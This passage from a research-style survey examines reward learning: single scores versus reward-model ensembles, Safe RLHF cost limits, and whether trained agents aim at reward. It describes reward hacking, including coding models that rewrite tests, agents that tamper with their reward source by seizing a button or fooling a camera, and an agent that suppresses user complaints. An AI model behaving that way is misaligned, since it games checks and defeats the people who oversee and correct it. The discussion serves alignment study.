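But training maximizes the average reward over many programs, and the average doesn't give passing strict priority over style. A model whose programs always pass and score 0.5 for style averages 1.5. A model whose programs pass only 80% of the time but then score 1.5 for style averages 0.8 × (1 + 1.5) = 2, so the less reliable model scores higher on the training target. A single reward can combine average results only as a weighted sum, so giving 0 for failure changes the weights but doesn't give reliability strict priority.

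### The trade-off in the training target

Ranking policies by their expected score under the reward model satisfies all four expected-utility axioms, whatever the raters' preferences. If disagreement among the raters produces a cycle of preferences, the fitted model gives the answers equal scores or scores one slightly higher. If the raters cannot compare happiness with justice, the model's scores still imply a trade-off between the two.

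*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks and situations where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. For a general-purpose chatbot, this is a serious objection to treating the reward model's score as a measure of what people want, but a weaker objection to training on that score, since developers may reasonably prefer a rough compromise to none.

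Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that developers often filter out examples on which raters disagree, which removes evidence of the conflict before the reward model is fitted. They gave four current models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the answers fully recognized the difficulty and dealt with it suitably. They present this as a demonstration, not a measurement of how models behave in general. Because they tested finished models, the result also can't separate the effect of using a single score from the effects of the rest of training.

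The limits of a single score therefore weaken the training argument's premise that one reward signal can express what developers want, but developers can still train on one. Fitting a reward model always produces a score, and nothing in the output shows when the raters had no common scale. The company with the admissions chatbot trained it as if a little convenience for most students outweighed a grant for the rest, although the company never made that decision.

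## Systems trained on several reward models or under constraints

Developers who distrust a single reward model can train several and combine their scores. They can also train one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and then train the language model to maximize helpfulness while limiting harm. Many of these methods still reduce the separate scores to one number per answer, and the language model trains on that number just as it would on the score from a single reward model.

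### When several models still give one score

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining the members' scores for an answer: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the scores' variance, which penalizes disagreement.

Suppose an ensemble has two members. Model 1 gives answer X a score of 1 and answer Y a score of 0, and Model 2 does the reverse.

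| Policy | Average score | Lowest score for each answer | Average minus variance | Lowest expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Even coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All three rules that Coste and colleagues tested give each answer a fixed score, so the coin toss is worth the same as X or Y. The right-hand column instead shows the lower of the two models' expected scores for the whole policy. Under this rule, the coin toss is better than every other policy. No fixed score can reproduce that, because any fixed score that makes a coin toss optimal also makes both answers optimal.

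In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out that objectives like the one in the right-hand column are hard to train on, because a sample of answers usually gives a biased estimate of how to improve the policy. In the coin toss, for example, a single answer always has a lowest score of 0, although the policy's true value is 0.5.

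The rules can also lead to different behavior. Suppose both models give a third answer, Z, a score of 0.4. The average favors X or Y, the lowest score per answer favors Z, and the lowest expected score still favors the coin toss. If the models are rival guesses about what makes a good answer, Z is the cautious choice, since one model rates X as worthless and the other rates Y as worthless. But if each model represents a different group of users, the coin toss may be fairer, because it gives each group its favorite answer half the time.

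In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The assumptions are that each member's preferences have a utility function, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever they have the same expected utility for every member. Skalse and Abate describe their own theorem on weighted sums as a version of Harsanyi's for reinforcement learning. So a company with one reward model per group of users can choose how much each group counts, but it cannot put the worst-off group's average first and still train on a fixed score.

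The per-answer rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one formula for an answer's effective reward:

−β × ln(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r is a member's score and the average is over the ensemble. This is the entropic risk measure again, applied to uncertainty about the reward. A very large β gives the average score and a very small one gives the lowest. In between, the formula is close to the average minus the variance divided by 2β. For answer X with β = 1, the formula gives 0.38 and the approximation 0.375. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.07 but the approximation gives −0.75, which is lower than either model's score. Choosing among these rules means deciding how far to trust the ensemble, but the result is always one score per answer.

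### What ensembles achieve

When a language model is trained against a learned reward model, its answers usually improve at first but often get worse later, even as their scores keep rising. Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent this. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human preferences, because human judges would have been expensive. They then trained much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, usually five to an ensemble, with different random seeds. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

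Coste and colleagues then either picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt or trained the language model by reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps. When they picked answers, ensembles improved the final result, as scored by the large model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented any late decline, but taking the plain average did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods only reduced the decline on their own, but prevented it when combined with a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which noticeably reduced performance.

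These results may be too favorable. Randomly reversed labels do not favor any kind of answer, whereas human raters often share a preference, such as for longer answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from human raters and were less optimistic. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models, for a total of 25 per task and size.

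The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples from the same source. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models that started from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Ensembles of reward models that started from different language models picked summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members all came from one language model and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the other reward models' errors. A separate language model, used as a judge, also favored the ensembles but found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

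Eisenstein and colleagues also had to solve a problem with taking the lowest score. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one member might score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others. That member would then always give the lowest score, and the other four would have no effect. The researchers changed the fitting method to keep the members' scores on a common level, but taking the lowest score still did worse overall than the other rules.

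Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three separate outputs did about as well as three full reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a single reward model that also estimates how uncertain each score is. Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate this uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026).

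### When every member makes the same mistake

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors. About 8% of the answers that raters had compared for the helpfulness task were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries and made them copy more of the original text. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, which avoids getting them wrong. The individual members rewarded these habits too, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model's answers far from the examples that raters saw, and that the reward models all extrapolate to these answers in the same wrong way.

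Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error reduces the benefit of an ensemble. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

They also prove an upper limit on how much, on average, the winning answer's score overstates its quality when a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers. If the errors, averaged across judges, follow a bell curve with variance v, the limit is √(2v ln K), apart from any constant error for the prompt. If each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and the developer picks from 100 answers, the limit is about 3.0 for one judge and 2.4 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding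 more such judges lowers the limit toward 2.1 but never below it. For any number of judges, the limit rises slowly as the developer compares more answers.

Developers cannot use the judges' scores to detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better and the judges were right. Afrin and Shihab conclude that developers need an outside measure of quality or some further assumption. One outside measure may not be enough, because its random errors look like an error that all the judges share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors solve that problem.

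This limitation also affects newer methods that look for disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever ensemble members or human raters disagree, and reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds. But a chatbot that writes too many lists would still get its full reward if every reward model scored lists highly.

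### Putting a price on harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on raters' judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on their judgments of harm. It then trains the language model to maximize reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit d.

To enforce the limit, the method charges a price for harm. The language model trains on the score

reward − λ × (cost − d),

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the language model on this score and adjusting the price, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also process images, estimates the current cost from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. At any moment the language model trains on one score per answer, but the score changes during training.

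In the two-option example, A has a reward and cost of 1, and B has a reward and cost of 0. The average cost cannot exceed 0.4, so the best policy chooses A 40% of the time. With a multiplier of λ, A scores 1 − λ and B scores 0, leaving out a constant that both scores share. The table shows the best policy for several values of λ, with and without a drift penalty of weight β = 1. The starting model chooses A half the time.

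| Multiplier λ | Score of A | Best policy without drift penalty | Share of A with drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Always A | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | Any mixture | 50% |
| 1.405 | −0.405 | Always B | 40% |
| 2 | −1 | Always B | 27% |

Without the drift penalty, no value of λ makes the 40/60 mixture the only optimal policy, and no other fixed score does either. At λ = 1 the mixture is optimal, but so is always choosing A, which exceeds the limit. An algorithm that found the best policy after every change in λ would therefore keep switching between A and B as λ moved above and below 1. Its policies might average 40% A even though none of them was the right mixture. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with a variant whose latest policy converges, not only the average of its policies.

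With the drift penalty, the best share of A is exp(1 − λ) / [exp(1 − λ) + 1]. This equals 0.4 when exp(1 − λ) = 2/3, so λ = 1 + ln 1.5, or about 1.405. A developer who knew this value could do without a limit or a changing λ by giving A a fixed score of −0.405 and B a score of 0. The 40/60 mixture would then be the only optimum of ordinary training with the drift penalty.

But the fixed score does not reproduce the developer's full ranking of policies. Choosing A half the time exceeds the limit and choosing it 20% of the time does not, so the developer prefers the 20% policy. With the drift penalty subtracted, however, the fixed score is about −0.20 for the 50% policy and about −0.27 for the 20% policy. If training stopped before reaching the optimum, selecting by the fixed score could therefore yield a policy that breaks the limit instead of one that keeps it.

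An adjustable penalty weight is also useful because developers don't know the right value in advance, and that value changes when the rewards do. Suppose A's reward rises to 2. If the weight stayed at 1.405, the best share of A would jump to 64%. The alternating updates would instead raise the weight to 2.405 and bring A back to 40%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward and cost by adjusting how the language model chooses its words, without retraining it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty. If such a penalty depends only on each answer's own cost, the objective is again one fixed score.

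### What the limit covers

A limit on average cost can allow very harmful answers as long as they are rare. Suppose a harmless answer costs −1, a dangerous one costs 4, and the limit is 0. The language model can then give dangerous answers 20% of the time, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the original aim is to keep each output's cost within a threshold, and that many methods relax this to a limit on the average because that is easier to work with.

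A limit on each answer would be stricter. A fixed score comes close to enforcing it, because a large enough gap in scores makes dangerous answers extremely rare even with a drift penalty. Blocking dangerous answers would enforce the limit exactly. Either approach works only if the cost model detects the danger.

Training may also fail to meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model satisfies its constraint, and proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. Even then, the limit applies to the average cost over a particular collection of prompts. If requests for dangerous information are more common among users than in the training prompts, the average cost can rise above the limit even if the language model does not change.

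### Rewards that depend on the current policy

The multiplier is one case of a reward that changes with the policy. Concave-utility reinforcement learning provides another, because its objective depends on how often the policy takes each action in each state. "Concave" means that an even mixture of two such patterns of behavior scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that in general no fixed reward can express such an objective, and that the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

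Their algorithm estimates how often the current policy visits each state and takes each action, then calculates how much the objective would increase if each happened slightly more often. It uses these increases as the reward for improving the policy, then recalculates them.

Suppose a robot is meant to divide its time evenly between a kitchen and a hall, with entropy as the measure of evenness. If it spends 80% of its time in the kitchen, each visit there earns a reward of about −0.8 and each visit to the hall earns about 0.6, so training sends it to the hall more often. Once it divides its time evenly, visits to either room earn the same reward. If the rewards stopped changing at that point, staying in the kitchen forever would earn as much as alternating, as with the multiplier of 1.

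Lin and colleagues prove that, in environments with a simple enough structure, the most efficient version of their method needs about as much data as comparable methods for ordinary rewards. This result allows for an error that depends on the kind of policy the method learns. Halving the rest of the error takes about four times as many runs. Goals of this form are therefore not necessarily much harder to learn than ordinary ones.

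GX-Chen and colleagues obtain random policies in a different way. They draw a reward function at random, let the language model write several answers, and count only the best one. Suppose X and Y are each correct under one of two equally likely reward functions, and the model writes two answers. Always writing X succeeds half the time. Choosing each answer by coin toss succeeds 75% of the time, because it fails only when both tosses pick the wrong answer. Tossing a coin is the only optimal policy, and its average reward per answer is no lower than that of always writing X. The objective doesn't fit the scalar form because it scores the answers as a set, as a company could score its chatbot's two election poems together.

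For single answers, a drift penalty makes these methods more like ordinary training. Suppose the objective is smooth and concave, and training with a drift penalty reaches the best policy. If the developer then fixes the rewards at their current values, that policy is still optimal, because small changes to the policy affect the fixed objective and the original in the same way. The drift penalty also makes it the only optimal policy. As with the multiplier of 1.405, some fixed score would have led to the same policy, although the developer could hardly have known that score beforehand.

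A simpler alternative is to train with many fixed weightings of the objectives and keep the policy that looks best. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tried this in small test environments, using 11 weightings when there were two objectives. In one environment, a submarine can take a small treasure nearby or spend more time reaching a larger one. Shah and Jeewa found that the method often lost good policies it had already discovered and favored some parts of the range of trade-offs.

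The missing compromises are not always a loss. For example, suppose three treasures worth 1, 3 and 10 take 1, 6 and 11 steps to reach. No weighting of value against steps makes the middle treasure the best choice, but tossing a coin between the other two yields an average of 5.5 in an average of 6 steps. Someone who cares only about averages would prefer the coin toss, while someone who wants a reasonable result on every trip might prefer the middle treasure.

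### Strict priority in training

A system can also put safety strictly first and use helpfulness only to break ties. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can replace these two priorities only if one of them is irrelevant to the choice of policy, or if the two rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

Exact ties in safety are rare, since developers can only estimate a policy's safety from a sample of its behavior. If one policy causes harm in 1.00% of tests and another in 1.01%, giving safety strict priority means choosing the first, even if the second is much more useful and the difference is due to chance. A developer would probably ignore differences below some tolerance, but its preferences can then form a cycle.

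| Policy | Risk of harm | Errands finished |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0% | 1 |
| Q | 1.8% | 2 |
| R | 2.6% | 3 |

If she ignores differences in risk of up to one percentage point, she prefers Q to P and R to Q, because in each case the preferred policy finishes more errands. But R is 1.6 points riskier than P, so she prefers P to R. She can avoid this cycle by measuring the tolerance from the safest policy available. That allows P and Q but rules out R. Her goal is then to finish the most errands within a limit on risk, and she can train for it with a multiplier.

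### Whether the resulting systems are safer

Developers have good reason to collect separate judgments of harm. The reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on harmlessness favored harmful answers far less often than the one they trained on helpfulness as well. A separate cost model preserves the information in those judgments, and a limit on its output lets developers decide how much harm to allow without guessing how heavily to penalize it. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that training with a multiplier lowered the cost scores of a small language model's answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful ones. However, a learned cost model produced those scores, so the result can't rule out harms that the cost model misses.

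Harms that the cost model misses could also weaken the penalty on harms it detects. Suppose the cost model detects instructions for making weapons but not bad medical advice. If training shifts the language model from the first to the second, the measured cost falls below the limit, and the algorithm lowers λ. This reduces the penalty for weapons instructions, even though the answers may be no safer overall.

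Limits can also be too strict. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that uses examples of expert behavior to infer what is forbidden. From 20 journeys through a small grid by two kinds of traveler, it correctly learned that water was off limits, but it also forbade ordinary squares that no traveler had happened to visit. This mistake, like the previous one, concerns cases that the training data did not cover, and replacing a reward with a constraint does not supply the missing data.

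The benefits so far come mainly from better information about harm and from caution where reward models disagree, and a fixed score can use both. An adjustable multiplier also helps find the right weight to give harm. To test whether it does anything more, developers could train one language model with a changing multiplier and another with the multiplier fixed from the start at the value the first run ended on. If the drift penalty and the cost model are the same, the two runs have the same ideal result, so any difference in safety would have to come from the course of training.

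## Whether a system's aims take the form of its training objective

The theorems about rewards and constraints describe a training objective and the policies that would do best on it. Training produces a network that may pursue something else. Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever it puts litter in a bin and a sensor in the bin detects the litter. After training, the robot might aim to clear the floor, to set off the sensor or to receive reward. All three aims lead to the same behavior in every training run, so developers can't tell from the rewards which one the robot has. The training argument depends on the aim being reward, or something closely tied to it.

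### What reward does during training

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the assumption that a system's aims take the form of its training objective. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

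His argument starts from the way training changes a network. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, each action changes the network's parameters by

step size × (reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(action | state),

where π is the probability that the network gives the action, and ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Reward appears only as a multiplier. It determines how far training pushes the network toward or away from what it has just done, and puts no idea of reward into the network. When the robot earns a reward for binning litter, training strengthens whatever produced that action, such as recognizing litter and reaching for it. If thoughts about reward played no part, training has no such thoughts to strengthen.

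Suppose the robot learns that a person delivers its reward by pressing a button. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since its past training reinforced decisions about litter. Pressing the button would also train the robot to press it more and to care less about litter. A robot that wants litter cleared therefore has a reason not to press the button.

One reply is that training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for agents that seek red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. So we can't infer that a system aims at reward just because training selected it for earning reward, though this doesn't show that reward optimizers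 are unlikely.

Textbook proofs that learning converges to the optimal policy don't settle the question either. In the algorithms they cover, a large reward in a distant state eventually raises the estimated value of every state that can lead to it. But a real agent can't try every action, because some would destroy it, so it may never learn that it could get more reward by seizing the button that delivers it.

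In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan with a model of the world. These include PPO, which developers often use to train language models. He had already acknowledged that training on many tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common. He had not analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. This is a large gap because such a model has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning and may already have thoughts about reward that further training could strengthen.

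### An agent that works out where its reward comes from

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach almost the opposite conclusion about a different kind of agent. Their idealized agent starts out ignorant of its environment and its goal, learns about both from observation, and plans accordingly.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Even with this perfect measure of value, the agent can hypothesize either that its reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera sees. Every observation fits both hypotheses until something comes between the box and the camera.

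Suppose the box reads 0.6 and the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely. If it holds a card marked "1" in front of the camera, it expects a reward of 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, or 0.8 on average. Improving the world until the box reads 0.7 would earn only 0.7. So the agent tries the card, receives 1, and learns that the card works.

According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent can always suppose that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and no observation can refute this. The agent therefore has an incentive to take control of how it receives its reward. They discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that plan only over the short term, imitate people or avoid risk.

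### Where the two arguments part

| | Turner | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent chooses | By tendencies that past reward strengthened | By planning toward a goal it infers from reward |
| What it learns about the source of reward | Possibly a lot, without coming to care about it | Rival hypotheses about what reward depends on |
| How it might discover tampering | By trying it, which a sensible agent avoids | By reasoning about untried actions |
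| What it pursues once it understands | Things that used to accompany reward | Control over the reward itself |

Both could be right about the agents they describe, but they disagree about which kind advanced training will produce. Turner sets aside AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, because he knows of no reason to think that real training approaches it.

The argument for tampering doesn't require reward to be the agent's ultimate aim. A competitive person may play a video game for points without valuing points for their own sake, and still use any trick that raises the score. An agent will also behave as a reward maximizer if it pursues success and keeps revising its idea of success to match whatever earned reward. This defense works only if the agent continues to let reward define success. A robot that simply wants a clean floor would have no reason to use the card trick,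 even though it would understand it.

Some agents learn mainly from their own experience and plan with a learned value function, which estimates future reward. Such an agent judges a plan by this estimate, not by the reward itself, so it can turn down an action that would earn a huge reward, as a person may refuse an addictive drug. If it does try the action, the estimate changes and it will want to repeat it. The agent might want its reward button pressed, because presses have always come just before reward, yet have no wish to open the wall and short the wire behind the button. It could acquire that wish if the wire were once shorted by accident and it received the reward.

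An agent that doesn't aim at its reward can still do harm if the reward leaves out something important. Some researchers propose training agents mostly by experience, with rewards based on measurements from the world. An agent meant to improve a user's fitness, for example, might earn reward for the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. It could do well by forcing the user to exercise, whether it aims at the reward or at the measurements. The user's complaints could correct it at first, but a more capable agent might find ways to prevent complaints. Language models get much of their behavior from imitating human text, so kind behavior in them is some evidence of a kind disposition. An agent trained almost entirely by experience would lack that source, so its designers would have to instill concern for people through the reward.

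### One reward can produce other kinds of aim

A network trained on a single number can end up with an aim that no scalar reward expresses. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel and loses 100 for driving over a flower bed, and no shortcut across the bed in training gains it more than 50 parcels. Avoiding the flowers is then best in every training run. The robot may have learned to trade flowers for parcels at a rate of 100 to 1, or never to cross the bed for any number of parcels. The second aim is a strict priority, which a scalar reward cannot in general express. The two aims would lead to different behavior only if a shortcut gained more than 100 parcels, which never happens in training.

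The same gap affects constraints. In the earlier example, where a limit on cost held option A to 40%, the trained network may have learned to choose A 40% of the time, or to subtract a penalty for cost from reward, using the penalty weight that training settled on. If A's reward then doubles, the first network still chooses A 40% of the time, but the second chooses it 64% of the time, because the algorithm that raised the penalty weight during training no longer runs. A third network might have learned to avoid only the harms that the cost model detected.

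So a network trained on reward could acquire a goal that provably can't be expressed as a reward. And even if the training objective includes a constraint, the finished system may not treat it as one.

### Tests for reward-seeking

Models trained by reinforcement learning have sometimes cheated on the checks that score their work, or evaded oversight while doing it. Cheating shows that a check was exploitable, but several aims could explain it. For example, a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might be able to pass by rewriting the tests. Researchers can vary the situation to distinguish three possible aims.

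| Situation | Aims at reward | Aims at passing tests | Aims at working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests editable, reward follows the tests | Edits the tests | Edits the tests | Writes working code |
| Tests editable, reward follows a hidden review of the code | Writes working code | Edits the tests | Writes working code |
| Tests locked, reward record editable | Edits the record | Writes code that passes | Writes working code |

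Only the first situation resembles ordinary training with an exploitable reward, and in it the first two aims look alike. The other two situations are versions of Turner's choice between reward and the task, and are informative only if the model understands and believes what researchers tell it about the source of its reward. Researchers could also mistake a model that edits tests out of habit for one that aims to pass them.

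Training a model on many different exploits would give a better test. The model might learn to edit tests, flatter a grader and skip tedious steps, which have little in common except that they raise its reward. Researchers could then offer it a new exploit that resembles none of these. If the model uses it at once, it is more likely to have a general aim, such as reward or a grader's approval, than a collection of separate habits.

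Even with a clear result, researchers would know what the model pursues but not the mathematical form of its aim. If a reward model reads a whole conversation, its rewards depend on the past, and so does the aim of a system that pursues them. To find the form of the aim, researchers would have to hold the present situation fixed and vary what came before it.

### Whether language models' choices fit a utility

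In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a utility in the choices of 23 language models, without assuming that it came from a reward. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and combined the answers.

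They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model should choose x over y with probability

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 84%.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A model that answered each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, so this is good evidence that preferences among the tested outcomes were nearly transitive. A linear readout of the larger models' internal activity also predicted the fitted utilities well.

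Mazeika and colleagues next tested choices under uncertainty by comparing the utility a model assigned to a lottery with the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when the lottery was "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" and the possible results were wins by individual candidates. A close match supports the independence axiom. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the scale of utility from choices between gambles, while Mazeika and colleagues derive it from how consistently a model chooses. A lottery's utility could differ from the average on this scale and match it on another.

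The method can hide unstable answers. If a model always says "A", swapping the order of the options makes it appear to choose each outcome half the time, which looks like indifference. Averaging can also hide inconsistency when a model has a preference. If it picks x 60% of the time under every wording, 40% of its answers contradict its usual choice, but its fitted utilities stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues report high correlations for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it across seven languages, different phrasings and option labels, and long passages of unrelated programming text. These are correlations between average utilities, so they rule out large shifts in the overall ranking but not contradictory answers to the same question.

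Asking in other ways also gave different results. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities affect more than the forced choices, but they leave many answers unexplained, and all the answers are statements about hypothetical cases.

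Two of the experiments come closer to testing for a Markov reward. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the good final state 70% of the time, and the other only 20%. With rewards of 1 for the good final state and 0 for the bad one, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They conclude that the models value some states as means to an end. But a model that liked both hard work and promotion for their own sake would produce much the same pattern.

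The second experiment offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. Its answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. If a payment n months away has a weight of 1/(1 + n/10), $1,800 in ten months is worth only $900, less than $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by another 20 months, they are worth about $333 and $450, so the later one is worth more. This reversal of preference violates temporal indifference unless the state includes the date.

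An agent that fixed the weights at the start and kept to them would still have a utility over histories. An agent that restarted the same curve each month would change its mind as the payments came closer, and no single utility over histories would describe its choices over time. The experiment always offered the first payment immediately, so it could not distinguish the two kinds of agent.

None of the experiments described here gives a system the same choice after different histories. Researchers could easily write such a test by asking a system whether a robot should clean a fragile carpet, first when nobody has cleaned it and then when somebody already has. If the system reversed its answer, that would count against a Markov reward that ignores earlier cleanings and would be consistent with a utility over histories.

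Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew more capable. They suspect overlapping pretraining data is the cause, and they warn against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values. If they are right about the data, some of these models' preferences come from text rather than reward training. But companies that reward similar behavior could produce the same convergence.

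### Whether errors become more systematic

A system with the wrong aim should fail in a consistent direction, while one with no stable aim should fail in different ways each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a robot is meant to stop on a line. If it always stops 2 cm too far, its mean squared error is 4 cm², all due to bias. If it stops 2 cm short half the time and 2 cm too far the other half, the error is still 4 cm², but it is all due to variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

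The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or its number of actions. Since models reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, even though both groups were about equally accurate.

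*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but suggests another cause. For many questions, short arguments may make only one or two options look plausible, while long arguments can support several. The correlation would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

The effect of size was less clear. In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions and a somewhat larger share on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that variance's share fell with size in the Gemma 3 family on four of five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that minimizes a mathematical function, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They interpret this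 as the networks learning the right objective faster than the ability to pursue it over many steps. RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a different aim.

He also objects to the measure, because a system whose errors are tiny but almost entirely random scores close to 100%, while a broken one that gives the same answer to everything scores 0%. In a reply, the researchers agreed that their original word, "coherence", had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for AI safety. Sohl-Dickstein, one of them, still expects measured trends in errors to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

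We can't infer the form of a system's aim from its error-incoherence either. Suppose the two-room robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between the two arrangements its owner likes equally. If researchers score each room against a key that lists only one arrangement, the robot gets both rooms wrong on half the days, and half of its measured error is variance. But the robot is perfectly pursuing one stable goal, which a Markov reward can't express unless something is added to the state.

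Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what developers intended. They expect the second part to dominate if models become more capable and the objective is badly specified, so they recommend more work on reward hacking and misspecified goals. Their tasks had well-defined correct answers, and they believe the training objectives involved little misspecification. The experiments therefore did not test whether a more capable model trained on a flawed reward moves closer to that reward or to the goal behind it.
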